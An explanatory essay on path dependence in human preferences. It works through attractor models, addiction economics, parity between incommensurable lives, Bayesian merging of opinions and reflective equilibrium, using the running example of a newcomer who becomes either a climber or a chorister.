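# Path dependence in human preferences: when it matters that people settle in different places

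## What it means for preferences to depend on their path

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the order or accidents of earlier events, as well as on its starting point. Economists have mostly studied path dependence in technologies and institutions, where a choice that suited temporary circumstances can long outlast them, as Puffert explains in *path dependence*. Human preferences can be path dependent too. What a person enjoys, values and believes at forty may depend a good deal on whom she happened to meet at twenty-five.

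Suppose a woman of twenty-five moves to a city where she knows nobody. In her first week, a colleague takes her to a climbing wall. She likes the people there and they become her friends. Ten years later she spends her weekends in the mountains, votes for the Greens and would find a large house a nuisance. Now suppose instead that the colleague is ill that week and a neighbour takes her to a choir practice. She likes those people too, and ten years later she sings twice a week, votes for a conservative party and is saving for a large house. Nothing about her when she arrived made one of these lives more likely than the other, and in either she would probably say that her life suits her.

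Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (2026), in *Friendship networks and political opinions*, measured something close to this at Sciences Po, a French university specialising in the social and political sciences. Before teaching began in 2013, the university put its new students into groups of about 16, by alphabetical order, for a week of games and guided tours of Paris, and then dissolved the groups. The following March, the researchers asked the students to place themselves on a political scale from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right). Two students differed by 1.93 points on average. The study's working paper, *Friendship Networks and Political Opinions* (2025), reports that the gap was 0.16 points smaller, about 8 per cent, between students who had shared a group, and that they were 17 percentage points more likely to be friends. From these two effects, the researchers estimated in the published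 version that friendship itself reduces the difference between two students by 44 per cent of the average gap.

So the first letters of a surname had a modest effect on students' politics half a year later. Few students seem to have converted their opponents, though. In the working paper, friendship had its strongest effect on pairs whose politics were already similar, and no significant effect on pairs who started far apart. The similar pairs often went on to join the same political associations. The 44 per cent figure also rests on the assumption that the groups affected opinions only through the friendships that outlasted them. Six months is too short to tell whether anyone's politics have settled.

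### A model with two endpoints

In the mathematics of systems that change by a rule, an attractor is a state that a system moves towards from nearby and then stays in. Mathematicians had not agreed on the most useful definition when Milnor wrote *On the Concept of Attractor* (1985), but this one is enough for a single quantity that comes to rest. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system moves to it. The Santa Fe Institute's glossary entry *basin of attraction* compares it to a river's drainage basin, in which all the surface water flows towards the lowest point. For a person, the equivalent of an attractor is an endpoint, the stable set of preferences or beliefs in which she settles.

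Let x stand for the woman's taste for climbing, from 0 (none at all) to 1 (she arranges her life around it), and let it change at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(x − 0.4).

The factor x keeps change slow when she hardly climbs, because she has little experience from which a taste could grow. The factor 1 − x keeps it slow when the taste is nearly complete. The sign of x − 0.4 sets the direction. Above 0.4, she enjoys an evening at the wall enough to go more often, which makes her a better climber and fonder of the company. Below 0.4, sore fingers put her off, so she goes less and the taste fades. The figure 0.4 is arbitrary, and any threshold between 0 and 1 would illustrate the same point.

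The rate is zero at 0, 0.4 and 1, so a taste at exactly one of these values does not move. At 0.05 the rate is 0.05 × 0.95 × (−0.35), or about −0.017, and x falls back to 0. At 0.95 the rate is about +0.026, and x climbs to 1. The rate is negative at 0.39 and positive at 0.41, so any departure from 0.4, however small, grows. The same result follows more quickly from the slope of the rate, −3x² + 2.8x − 0.4. The slope is −0.4 at x = 0 and −0.6 at x = 1, and a negative slope means that small disturbances shrink. At x = 0.4 the slope is +0.24, so small disturbances grow. So 0 and 1 are attractors, and 0.4 is the dividing point between their basins.

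Suppose two women arrive with tastes of 0.35 and 0.45, a difference that a questionnaire could easily miss. Their tastes move to about 0.26 and 0.57 after 5 units of time, 0.10 and 0.87 after 10, and 0.02 and 0.99 after 15, so the gap between them grows from 0.10 to 0.97.

It would take a push of more than 0.4 to dislodge the woman who has settled at 0, and more than 0.6 to dislodge the one who has settled at 1. These widths measure how hard each endpoint is to leave, not how good it is, and nothing in the equation makes 1 better than 0.

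The same equation can describe a population. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, models a society in which everyone has one of two cultural traits. Newcomers acquire a trait partly through conformism, which favours whichever is common, and partly according to how much each trait benefits the people who have it. If conformism is the only force, and a trait needs a 40 per cent share before conformism starts to favour it, Bowles's rules imply the same attractors and dividing point as the climbing model, with x now the share of people who have the trait. When both forces operate, a trait can persist even though it benefits people less than the other would, because conformism favours it for being common. The fact that people have settled on a trait is therefore weak evidence that they are better off with it.

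Models with more variables can behave similarly. *Veblen effects and broken windows in an environmental OLG model* (2025) simulates an economy of successive generations whose concern for the environment changes. In one configuration, a small improvement fades, while a small fall in environmental quality or in green preferences sends the economy to a worse equilibrium.

### Starting point, order and chance

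The two women at 0.35 and 0.45 ended in different places because they started in different places. Strictly speaking, this is sensitivity to the starting point, not path dependence, since nothing happened to either of them along the way. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) lists confusing the two among five common misunderstandings in the literature.

The order of experiences can change where a person's taste settles, even when the starting point and the experiences are the same. Suppose a woman starts at 0.45 and has two experiences 5 units of time apart. A holiday in the Alps adds 0.1 to her taste for climbing, and a frightening fall takes away 0.1. If the holiday comes first, she rises to 0.55, drifts up to about 0.83, drops to 0.73 after the fall and then continues towards 1. If the fall comes first, she drops to 0.35 and drifts down to about 0.26. The holiday then raises her only to 0.36,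 which is still below the dividing point, so her taste for climbing dies out.

Chance can change where a person settles even without a sequence of events. Suppose the fall is the only event, and it happens only if a loose hold comes away. Starting from 0.45, she ends at 0 if she falls and at 1 if she doesn't. The colleague's illness is the chance event in the story of the climbers and the choir. In real lives, a lucky meeting and a slight difference in starting point are hard to tell apart afterwards. The alphabetical groups at Sciences Po are useful for separating the two because the students did not choose whom they would spend the week with.

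Page uses an urn to show that chance can matter a great deal even when order does not. The urn starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. Early draws have a lasting effect, and the share of maroon balls can settle at 80 per cent, 63 per cent or any other figure. But after three maroon draws and one brown draw, in any order, the urn holds four maroon balls and two brown ones, so the odds for the next draw are the same. Page reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which the order of events can matter and calls this one "phat-dependent", an anagram. For preferences, a wider sense of "path-dependent" that covers both is more useful, because a life shaped by a single meeting depends on its path as much as one shaped by the order of events.

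The lasting effect disappears if each draw instead adds a ball of the opposite colour. A run of maroon then makes brown more likely, and the urn always drifts back towards equal numbers. A person who longs for company after a quiet month and for quiet after a busy one may be like this. Her recent past affects what she wants this week, but not where her preferences eventually settle.

Page also draws on the Ergodic Theorem, which implies that permanent effects of history are rarer than people tend to suppose. The theorem covers processes with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. If such a process can get from any state to any other, however unlikely the route, it has only one long-run pattern, which its history does not affect. By the same reasoning, if accidents of every size keep happening, each of the two climbers will eventually cross 0.4, and later cross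 back.

Page notes, however, that the wait can be so long that the prediction becomes meaningless, and this qualification matters a great deal for human beings. If an accident large enough to change a settled taste happens once in two hundred years, the difference between two people's tastes is permanent for their purposes. Whether people's preferences are that stable is an empirical question, and experiments in which a change of wording alters people's choices suggest that some preferences never settle.

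### Tastes, values and beliefs

Economists call preferences endogenous when the circumstances under study help form them. The older assumption was that people's preferences are already formed. Bowles traces it to Thomas Hobbes, who asked his readers to imagine men who had sprung out of the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and with no ties to each other. The assumption is convenient because it lets economists study how well a market serves people without considering how it shapes their preferences.

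Bowles defines preferences broadly as reasons for behaviour, meaning attributes of a person that, along with her beliefs and capacities, account for what she does in a given situation. Preferences include tastes, such as a liking for steep rock, as well as habits, addictions and values. A value, unlike a taste, is a standard by which a person judges things, including her own tastes. Beliefs are not preferences. Bowles takes aspirin because he dislikes pain and believes that aspirin relieves it, and only the dislike is a preference.

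The distinction matters because a belief can be false. If the climber and the chorister disagree about what a carbon tax does to emissions, evidence could in principle show that one of them is wrong, but it could not show that climbing is the mistaken taste and singing the correct one. Values are harder to place because philosophers disagree about whether they can be right or wrong. In practice, these categories overlap. Bowles remarks that his enjoyment of ice cream may depend on his believing that it does not make him fat, so learning that it does could spoil it for him.

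Preferences can also conflict within one person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how artificial intelligence affects what people want, divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments bound up with identity, and abstract values. A woman can think of herself as a climber, value her health and still want to stay on the sofa this evening. How she rates her own life may depend on which of these kinds of preference she judges it by.

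Bowles distinguishes a new preference from new behaviour by whether it carries over to other settings. If the woman climbs only because her friends are at the wall on Tuesdays, her situation has changed, but her preferences may not have. If she moves to a flat country and looks for a wall there, she has acquired a reason for acting that no longer depends on the setting that produced it. Bowles thinks people usually acquire such reasons the way they acquire an accent, without setting out to. He cites William Labov's research on speech in Philadelphia, which found that people learn their basic way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers.

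The changes can be quick. Bowles describes a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke had people carry out sets of tasks for less than four hours. Afterwards, the researchers found changes in the participants' attitudes to subjects nobody had mentioned, including the family. But Bowles cautions that few of the effects he attributes to markets and other economic institutions are supported by evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

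### What choices can show

Economists commonly infer preferences from choices. If the woman goes to the wall when she could have gone to the choir, they infer that she prefers the wall. This works well when the preference existed beforehand and stays the same, but badly when choosing changes it. Kanwal and Tran summarise psychological research in which people often valued an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A newcomer to a city has many such preferences.

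*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (2026), a purely theoretical paper, formalizes the problem that a past choice both gives information about what someone already liked and changes what she will like next. Models that include both effects can produce patterns of choice that are impossible in models where preferences evolve independently of what people choose. Some records of choice could therefore show, in principle, that people's choices had changed their preferences. But the models with both effects can also produce every pattern that the simpler models can, so an observer who sees one of those patterns cannot tell which process produced it.

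The two women in the climbing model start only 0.10 apart, but after 15 units of time one never climbs and the other hardly does anything else. Someone who first met them then could easily conclude that they had always been very different people and that each had found what suited her. Judged by her current preferences, each woman does have almost exactly what she wants, but the same would be true if she had ended up in the other's place.

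### Three standpoints and four cases

Anyone who judges one endpoint better than another does so from a standpoint, which is the set of preferences used to judge outcomes. A person whose preferences could go either of two ways has three standpoints: the preferences she had before the change, and those she would have at each endpoint. The ratings in the table, out of 10, are invented for illustration.

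| Case | Standpoint | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Before the change | 6 | 6 |
| | At endpoint A | 8 | 8 |
| | At endpoint B | 7 | 7 |
| Mirrored | Before the change | 5 | 5 |
| | At endpoint A | 9 | 4 |
| | At endpoint B | 4 | 9 |
| Regretted (B) | Before the change | 8 | 3 |
| | At endpoint A | 9 | 2 |
| | At endpoint B | 7 | 3 |
| Endorsed but worse (B) | Before the change | 8 | 3 |
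| | At endpoint A | 9 | 4 |
| | At endpoint B | 4 | 9 |

Ratings are safest to compare within a row, where they are all based on the same set of preferences. An 8 from the woman at twenty-five may not represent the same amount as an 8 from the woman at forty, so adding up a column assumes a common scale that may not exist.

In the equal case, each standpoint rates the two outcomes the same. The woman might have become a tea drinker or a coffee drinker, and either way she thinks the other would have been just as good. The climbers and the choir are a mirrored case. As a newcomer she had no preference between them, but whichever group she ends up with, she is glad of the life she has and would not swap. For a regretted case, suppose the first people she met were heavy gamblers. She would have turned that life down beforehand, and now that she is in it she wishes she had gone to the choir, even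 on evenings when she badly wants to place a bet.

The endorsed but worse case is more awkward. Suppose she joined a sect, broke with her family and handed over her savings, and she is content and says so. The ratings at the two endpoints are the same as in the mirrored case, and only the row for her earlier self differs. If that row carries no authority, the two cases are equivalent unless some standard outside her, such as health or truth, counts against the sect. Much of the disagreement about path dependence in preferences is about whether anything can distinguish such cases.

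People could take four views of these cases. Those who think different endpoints are harmless have their strongest support in the equal case, and most of them would say the same of the climbers and the choir. Those who think some endpoints are worse can start with the gambler, because nobody, including her, defends where she ended up. The third view, that evidence and reflection would remove the differences, is most persuasive in the endorsed but worse case, at least where the endorsement depends on a mistake. A woman who found out what the sect had done with her savings, for example, might stop approving of where she ended up. The fourth view, that the route is what matters, fits the mirrored case best. The ratings there don't settle which endpoint is better, and they would be the same if the colleague had been paid to recruit her.

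## The view that different endpoints are harmless

People who think that different endpoints are harmless can accept that people miss out on things. The woman who joined the choir has no mountains in her life, and no amount of choral music replaces them. James Griffin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* surveys, calls this feature of choices "irreplaceability". Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may feel it even if she clearly prefers vanilla. Those who hold the view claim only that, although the chorister misses out on the mountains, her life as a whole is no worse than the one she would have had as a climber.

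### Two careers and a pay rise

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic kinds of good, which do not reduce to one. It suggests that some good lives have no ranking, but it does not prove it, since two lives that contain different goods might still be comparable overall. A stronger argument starts from an example in Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. They might simply be equally good. To test this, suppose the law firm raises its offer from £80,000 a year to £81,000. The argument then runs:

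1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The legal career with the pay rise is better than the legal career without it.
3. The legal career with the pay rise is not better than the musical one.
4. So the legal career, even without the pay rise, was not exactly as good as the musical one.

Most people who are torn between a career in law and one in music would still be torn if one of them came with an extra £1,000. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made that one the better choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. Philosophers often call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

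The argument also shows why exact equality is a poor test of whether different endpoints are harmless. If the climbing life and the choir life were equal, one more free weekend a year for climbers would make the choir life the worse of the two. Few pairs of lives could pass this test, and those that did would fail it after any small improvement to one of them. A more sensible test is whether either endpoint is worse than the other. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a similar standard for choices, under which a person is justified in choosing an option if no other available option is better.

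A person can pass this weaker test at every move and still end up worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the same two careers. Suppose the clarinettist leaves her orchestra for a legal job slightly worse than the one she once turned down. The difference is small, so the new job is still not worse than her musical career. Later she leaves law for a musical job slightly worse than her first. This job is not worse than the legal job she left, but it is worse than the musical career she started with. Enough moves of this kind could leave her much worse off.

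The philosopher John Broome replies that someone who chooses law over music has also chosen it over any lesser career in music. If she later takes the lesser musical career, she must disown her earlier choice or her position makes no sense. This may be good advice for people who choose their careers, but it gives less protection to someone who moves from one way of life to another through a series of accidents. Even if each step was harmless, we still need to compare the endpoint she reached with the others she could have reached.

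### Parity

Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that two things, such as two lives, can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being on a par. She thinks it matters because a person may rationally choose either of two options that are on a par, whereas nobody can be justified in choosing one truly incomparable option over another.

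Chang argues that such options are comparable by linking them through a chain of small differences. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, and their arts are too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the one before. The last is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable to him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". An argument of the same form would show that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap.

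Joshua Gert, another philosopher, tried to represent the same cases by giving each option a range of values instead of a single number. One option is better than another only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. Suppose the legal career has a range of 60–80 and the musical one a range of 55–85. Neither is better, and a pay rise that moves the legal range to 61–81 does not change this, which is the desired result. But 61–81 also overlaps with 60–80, so the rule implies that the legal career with the pay rise is no better than the same career without it. Chang rejects Gert's model, arguing that it violates basic axioms of comparison.

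Wlodek Rabinowicz's account avoids this difficulty and fits path-dependent preferences particularly well. He holds that one thing is better than another if people are rationally required to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if it is rationally permissible to prefer either. In the mirrored case, each woman rated her own life 9 and the other's 4. Suppose an improvement to the climbing life raises both women's ratings of it by half a point. Both prefer the improved climbing life to the original, but the chorister still rates it only 4.5, far below her 9 for the choir life. If both women's preferences are rationally permissible, the improved climbing life is better than the original but not better than the choir life, just as in the small-improvement argument. Each woman can therefore think the other's life would be much worse for her without either woman being worse off than the other.

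Raz gives another reason why people with different settled values might both be right. Many married people would be indignant if a stranger offered them money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that refusing to weigh companionship against money is part of what it takes to have a companion. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, because anyone who took the money would then be irrational. On his view, someone who is willing to weigh the two may still have a fulfilling life, but one without companionship. Chang objects that whether two goods are incommensurable then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. Those conventions may depend on whom she happened to meet.

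None of this shows that any particular pair of endpoints is on a par. The woman in the sect prefers her life as firmly as the chorister does, but it is on a par with the life she would otherwise have had only if reason permits that preference, which her family would dispute. Even with the climber and the chorister, people may be unable to rank the two lives because they know too little about them, so one could be worse although nobody can tell which. Broome and others suggest instead that "at least as good as" is vague in the way "bald" is. On their view, it may be neither true nor false that the chorister is worse off, so nobody could say definitely that her endpoint was harmless.

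### Changed tastes as accumulated experience

Stigler and Becker (1977) took nearly the opposite approach. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, they proposed that economists treat everyone's tastes as stable and much alike, and explain differences in behaviour by differences in prices and incomes. On this approach, the climber and the chorister want the same basic things but have learned to get them in different ways.

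In their theory, people get utility (economists' measure of how well an outcome satisfies someone's preferences) from things they produce for themselves, using goods they buy, their time and their skills. One of these things is music appreciation. The amount a person produces, M, depends on the hours she spends on music and on her "music capital", the skill she has built up through earlier listening and education. Her utility function is U(M, Z), where Z is everything else she enjoys, and this function never changes.

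Suppose a beginner needs four hours of singing to get as much enjoyment from music as an experienced chorister gets in one. If both value their time at £15 an hour, that enjoyment costs the beginner £60 and the chorister £15. The chorister gets more of her enjoyment from music because experience has made it cheaper for her, though an observer would probably say she had acquired a taste for it. Stigler and Becker call this a beneficial addiction. In a harmful addiction, experience has the opposite effect. Past heroin use reduces the euphoria from each dose, so a user unwilling to accept much less euphoria takes more heroin and still gets less euphoria than before.

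The theory can also explain why older people are slower to adopt new ways of life, without assuming that their tastes are more rigid. A seventy-year-old chorister has a lot of musical skill that would be useless for rock climbing, and few years left to benefit from learning to climb. A twenty-five-year-old woman has less to give up and more time to benefit from whatever she learns.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, worked out how consumption changes over time when past consumption has this kind of effect. They write S for the stock of past consumption, which grows with current consumption, c, and fades at a steady rate. A person is potentially addicted to something if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. In simplified notation, this happens when

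(r + 2f)a > b.

Here r measures how heavily she discounts the future, and f is the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. The quantity a is how much a larger stock increases the value of consuming a little more, and b is how quickly each further addition to the stock becomes less beneficial or more harmful. So past consumption must raise the value of present consumption by enough to outweigh the consequences for the future, which is more likely if she is impatient.

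If the effect is strong at first and weakens as the stock grows, there can be two steady states above zero. Suppose a fifth of the stock S fades each period, and a woman's best level of consumption is c = 0.4S − 0.02S² − 0.32, or zero when this is negative. The numbers are invented, but the curve has the shape Becker and Murphy describe.

| Stock (S) | Consumption (c) | Amount that fades (0.2S) | Change in stock |
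|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.235 | 0.3 | −0.065 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.66 | 1.8 | −0.14 |

At a stock of 2 or 8, consumption exactly replaces what fades. A woman whose stock is slightly below 2 consumes too little to maintain it, so it shrinks and she eventually stops. If her stock is slightly above 2, she consumes more than enough to maintain it, so it grows until it reaches 8. The two attractors are 0 and 8, and 2 is the dividing point, like 0.4 in the climbing model. Becker and Murphy think this is why few people smoke or use cocaine in small, steady amounts.

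A chance event can move someone across the dividing point. If her stock starts at 1.5 and a stressful year adds 1, it ends at 8 instead of 0. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who took up heroin or alcohol under the stress of the Vietnam War and continued at home. Two people with the same utility function and wealth who face the same prices can become addicted to different degrees because of what has happened to them.

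The fixed utility function makes it possible to compare endpoints that the mirrored ratings could not rank. The person has the same preferences from all three standpoints, and only her stock differs. An economist who knew the function could calculate her lifetime utility from each stock and see which was higher.

But this comparison often counts against the view that different endpoints are harmless. If a good is harmful in Becker and Murphy's sense, a larger stock of past consumption reduces a person's later utility and earnings. So if stress has pushed a woman from 1.5 to 2.5, her prospects are worse than before, even though the path to 8 is now her best course. The theory supports the narrower claim that people do as well as they can from wherever events have put them. Becker and Murphy accept that addicts are often unhappy, since unhappy events may have led to the addiction, but argue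 that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming.

Stigler and Becker admitted that nobody could directly prove their assumption of stable tastes, and defended it as useful for explaining behaviour. This is a reasonable way to defend a method of prediction, but a weaker basis for judging whose life is better. If climbing really changed what the woman wants, a single utility function might predict her weekends accurately and still misrepresent how good each life would be for her.

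### Addicts who want to stop

Later economists questioned whether addicts do as well as they can. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, first found evidence that smokers look ahead, which partly supports Becker and Murphy. They compared the dates on which American states enacted cigarette tax increases with the dates on which the increases took effect. Birth records from 1989 to 1996, which in most states included whether the mother smoked, showed that women smoked less once a state had announced an increase, before it took effect.

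But a person can look ahead and still fail to follow her own plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a model in which she gives extra weight to the present by multiplying all later benefits and harms by a number between 0 and 1. Suppose this number is 0.7, and a cigarette tomorrow will bring 8 units of pleasure at once and 10 units of harm later. Today, both are in the future, so she weighs a pleasure of 5.6 against a harm of 7 and plans not to smoke. The next day, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so she weighs 8 against 7 and smokes.

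Smokers' behaviour offers some support for this model. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56 per cent said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31 per cent had stopped by then. Some smokers also try to discourage themselves from smoking. In one experiment, participants tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette they smoked above their daily limit. A person who expected to follow her plans would have no reason to do this. Gruber and Köszegi estimated that smokers do themselves about $30 of harm per pack, roughly 100 times the estimated harm to other people. In Becker and Murphy's model, smokers have already taken that $30 into account, so it gives a government no reason to tax them, but in Gruber and Köszegi's model, even a modest failure to follow plans justifies raising the tax by at least a dollar a pack.

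Gruber and Köszegi could not tell from their data which model was correct, because both predict that smokers will respond to future prices in much the same way. They acknowledge that failed attempts to quit could also come from people who were learning how hard quitting is, or hoping to find a time when it would be easy. They think this unlikely because smokers try so often. According to one estimate they cite, the average smoker tried to quit every eight and a half months, and more than half of serious attempts failed within a week.

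Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, went further and modelled some drug use as a mistake. In their theory, a person in a "cold" state considers all her options and their consequences. Cues that she associates with past use, such as a familiar street, can put her into a "hot" state, in which she takes the drug regardless of her preferences. This becomes more likely the more she has used it. Her consumption in a hot state is therefore not evidence that she prefers to consume. Bernheim and Rangel point out that addicts sometimes describe taking a drug as a mistake even as they take it, which is hard to explain if each dose is part of a plan they endorse.

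Veterans who were addicted to heroin or opium at the end of the Vietnam War relapsed much less often than other young male addicts of the same period. Bernheim and Rangel also interpret this evidence differently, suggesting that the veterans relapsed less because they encountered fewer reminders of their drug use in the United States. If so, many of them had never reached a stable endpoint, and their behaviour had depended on where they were.

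These objections don't easily apply to the chorister, who isn't trying to give up singing and doesn't call each rehearsal a mistake. The economists' defence of different endpoints is therefore more convincing for her than for the gambler who regrets gambling. It remains uncertain whether the defence works for the woman in the sect. She too follows her plans and approves of the result, but her approval could be mistaken in other ways, and people can also be content because they have learned to expect little.

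### Variety as insurance

John Stuart Mill defended differences between people partly because they benefit everyone else. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that because people are fallible, society needs different "experiments of living" to find out what various ways of life are worth. If everyone settled in the same place, nobody would discover what was wrong with it. Different endpoints could also be a hedge, just as an investor who buys shares in ten companies is unlikely to lose everything at once.

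Suppose ten towns each adopt a way of bringing up children, and every way has a 20 per cent chance of turning out badly. If all ten adopt the same one, the chance that it turns out badly in every town is 20 per cent. If they adopt ten different ones and the risks are independent, that chance falls to about one in ten million. In both cases, though, the average number of towns where it turns out badly is two. Variety makes failure in every town far less likely, but on its own it does not improve the prospects of a child born in one of them.

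Her prospects improve only if the towns can learn from each other. If the two unlucky towns notice how the other eight are doing and copy one of them, their mistake lasts a generation instead of indefinitely. Path dependence makes this learning hard because people tend to judge other ways of life by the preferences they acquired in their own. In the mirrored case, the chorister could study the climber's life closely and still rate it 4. At Sciences Po, friendship had no significant effect on the politics of students who started far apart, which suggests that people may learn least from those who differ from them most. Newcomers who have not yet settled can compare the available lives better, and by Stigler and Becker's reasoning they also have the most to gain from choosing well.

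Even when towns learn from each other's differences, this does not show that the differences were harmless. If none of the ten ways of bringing up children was better than another, no town could improve by copying another. The experiments are most useful when some of them fail, and the other eight towns learn from failures that harm the children of the two unlucky towns.

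## The view that evidence and reflection remove the differences

Some philosophers think that people who have settled in different places would come to agree if they had enough evidence and thought about it for long enough. On this view, path dependence is real but temporary. Similarly, ten towns that keep learning from each other's failures may eventually all bring up their children in much the same way. There is a mathematical proof that this kind of agreement will happen for some beliefs, but the case is much weaker for values.

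### Two opinions about carbon taxes

Suppose the climber and the chorister disagree about how often emissions fall after a country introduces a carbon tax. The climber starts as if she had already seen emissions fall after eight of nine such taxes, so she gives the next tax an 89 per cent chance of success. The chorister starts as if she had seen one success in nine, so she gives it 11 per cent. They then follow the same new cases, in which emissions fall 65 per cent of the time, and each adds these to her original nine. After n new cases, k of them successful, the climber's estimate is (8 + k)/(9 + n) and the chorister's is (1 + k)/(9 + n).

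| New cases | Successes | Chorister's estimate | Climber's estimate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 11% | 89% | 78 |
| 20 | 13 | 48% | 72% | 24 |
| 100 | 65 | 61% | 67% | 6 |
| 600 | 390 | 64% | 65% | 1 |

The gap is 7/(9 + n) whatever the new cases show, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. The starting opinions and the figure of 65 per cent come from QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture in which two people predict the tosses of a biased coin.

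Both women follow Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result in 1962. Suppose two people follow Bayes' rule while they observe the same endless series of events, and neither gives a probability of zero to anything the other considers possible. Each can then be certain that their forecasts will merge, meaning that they will eventually give almost the same probability to every statement about the rest of the series. A slide summarising the theorem in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory* (Parmigiani, 2012) describes the people it covers as rational and "not too opinionated".

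The carbon-tax example strictly needs a different theorem. Each woman spreads her probability over every possible success rate, so she gives zero probability to the rate being exactly 65 per cent. Blackwell and Dubins's result does not cover events to which both people give zero probability, but QuantEcon notes that the two opinions still converge here, by the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. Complete merging is also slower than one might infer from the table. After 600 tosses in QuantEcon's simulation, the two people differed by only about 1 percentage point on the next toss, but they still differed by 23 points on at least one statement about the long run.

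### How merging fails

If instead the climber is certain that the success rate is exactly 70 per cent and the chorister that it is exactly 30 per cent, each will put any surprising run of cases down to luck, and neither will ever change their estimate. If the woman in the sect assigns zero probability to its leader being a fraud, no bank statement can change her mind. If she allowed even a one-in-a-million chance, evidence could persuade her, though it might take a great deal of it.

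The theorem also assumes that both people see the same evidence. Path dependence makes this unlikely, because the friends who influence a person's opinions also influence what she reads and hears. The climber's friends may send her articles about carbon taxes that succeeded, while the chorister's friends send her articles about ones that failed. Both women could reason perfectly from what they have seen and still disagree more than before.

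Even with shared evidence, forecasts merge only on questions that the evidence could eventually answer. The two women might come to agree about what emissions will be in every future year but not about whether the tax was the cause, if nothing they will ever observe depends on the answer. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement could take, and people have only decades rather than an endless series of observations. They follow Bayes' rule imperfectly at best.

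It is also unclear what would count as evidence about values. The climber and the chorister could agree about every observable consequence of both lives, including how happy each would be in either, and still each rate her own life far higher.

### What fully rational people would want

Some disagreements about values would disappear if people agreed about the facts. For example, two people may disagree about whether to legalise euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether people in the future will come to agree about what is good.

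The philosopher Michael Smith made a much stronger claim in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that a person has a reason to do whatever she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and reasons well, which includes adjusting her desires until they form a coherent and unified set. Smith argued that when people talk about reasons, they assume that everyone who was fully rational would want the same things done in the same circumstances. He concluded that if this assumption is false, nobody has any reasons of this kind. His evidence for the assumption was that moral argument often brings people to agree.

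This claim still leaves room for variety, because Smith counts a person's tastes among her circumstances. Fully rational people could all agree that the woman who loves climbing should spend her weekends climbing and the woman who loves singing should spend hers singing. It is less clear what they would want for the newcomer of twenty-five, who does not yet have either taste.

In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement. He thought that some things matter whatever anyone wants, so agreement would be a sign of the truth but would not make it true. He predicted that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He accepted that deep disagreement under those conditions would be a serious problem for his view. He also argued that the best versions of three rival moral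 theories support the same principles, and compared their defenders to climbers on different sides of one mountain.

Smith and Parfit both rely on idealization. They imagine a person with more facts, more time or more consistency, and treat what she would then value as a guide to what she should value. They hope that this would lead everyone to the same values.

### One person, several equilibria

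The philosopher John Rawls described the best-known way of reflecting on values. A person starts with judgements she is confident in and looks for general principles that fit them. Where the two conflict, she changes one or the other until they agree, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, this method is the dominant one in moral and political philosophy.

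A person can often reach agreement between her judgements and principles in more than one way. Suppose the chorister thinks that it would be wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit, but that she may buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a child in a distant country. Then she accepts an argument, derived from the philosopher Peter Singer, that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. These three beliefs are inconsistent, and she can resolve the conflict by giving up any one of them. If she gives up her belief about buying the suit, she may give away much of her income for the rest of her life. If she decides that distance matters after all, she can go on much as before. Her choice may depend on whether she first discusses the problem with someone who works for a charity or with someone who sells expensive suits.

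Rawls wanted people to consider every plausible principle and all the arguments for it. This would make what they came across first matter less, but he doubted that anyone could do it. He also acknowledged, but set aside, the possibility that even one person has no unique equilibrium, because the result could depend on her initial judgements or on the course of her reflection.

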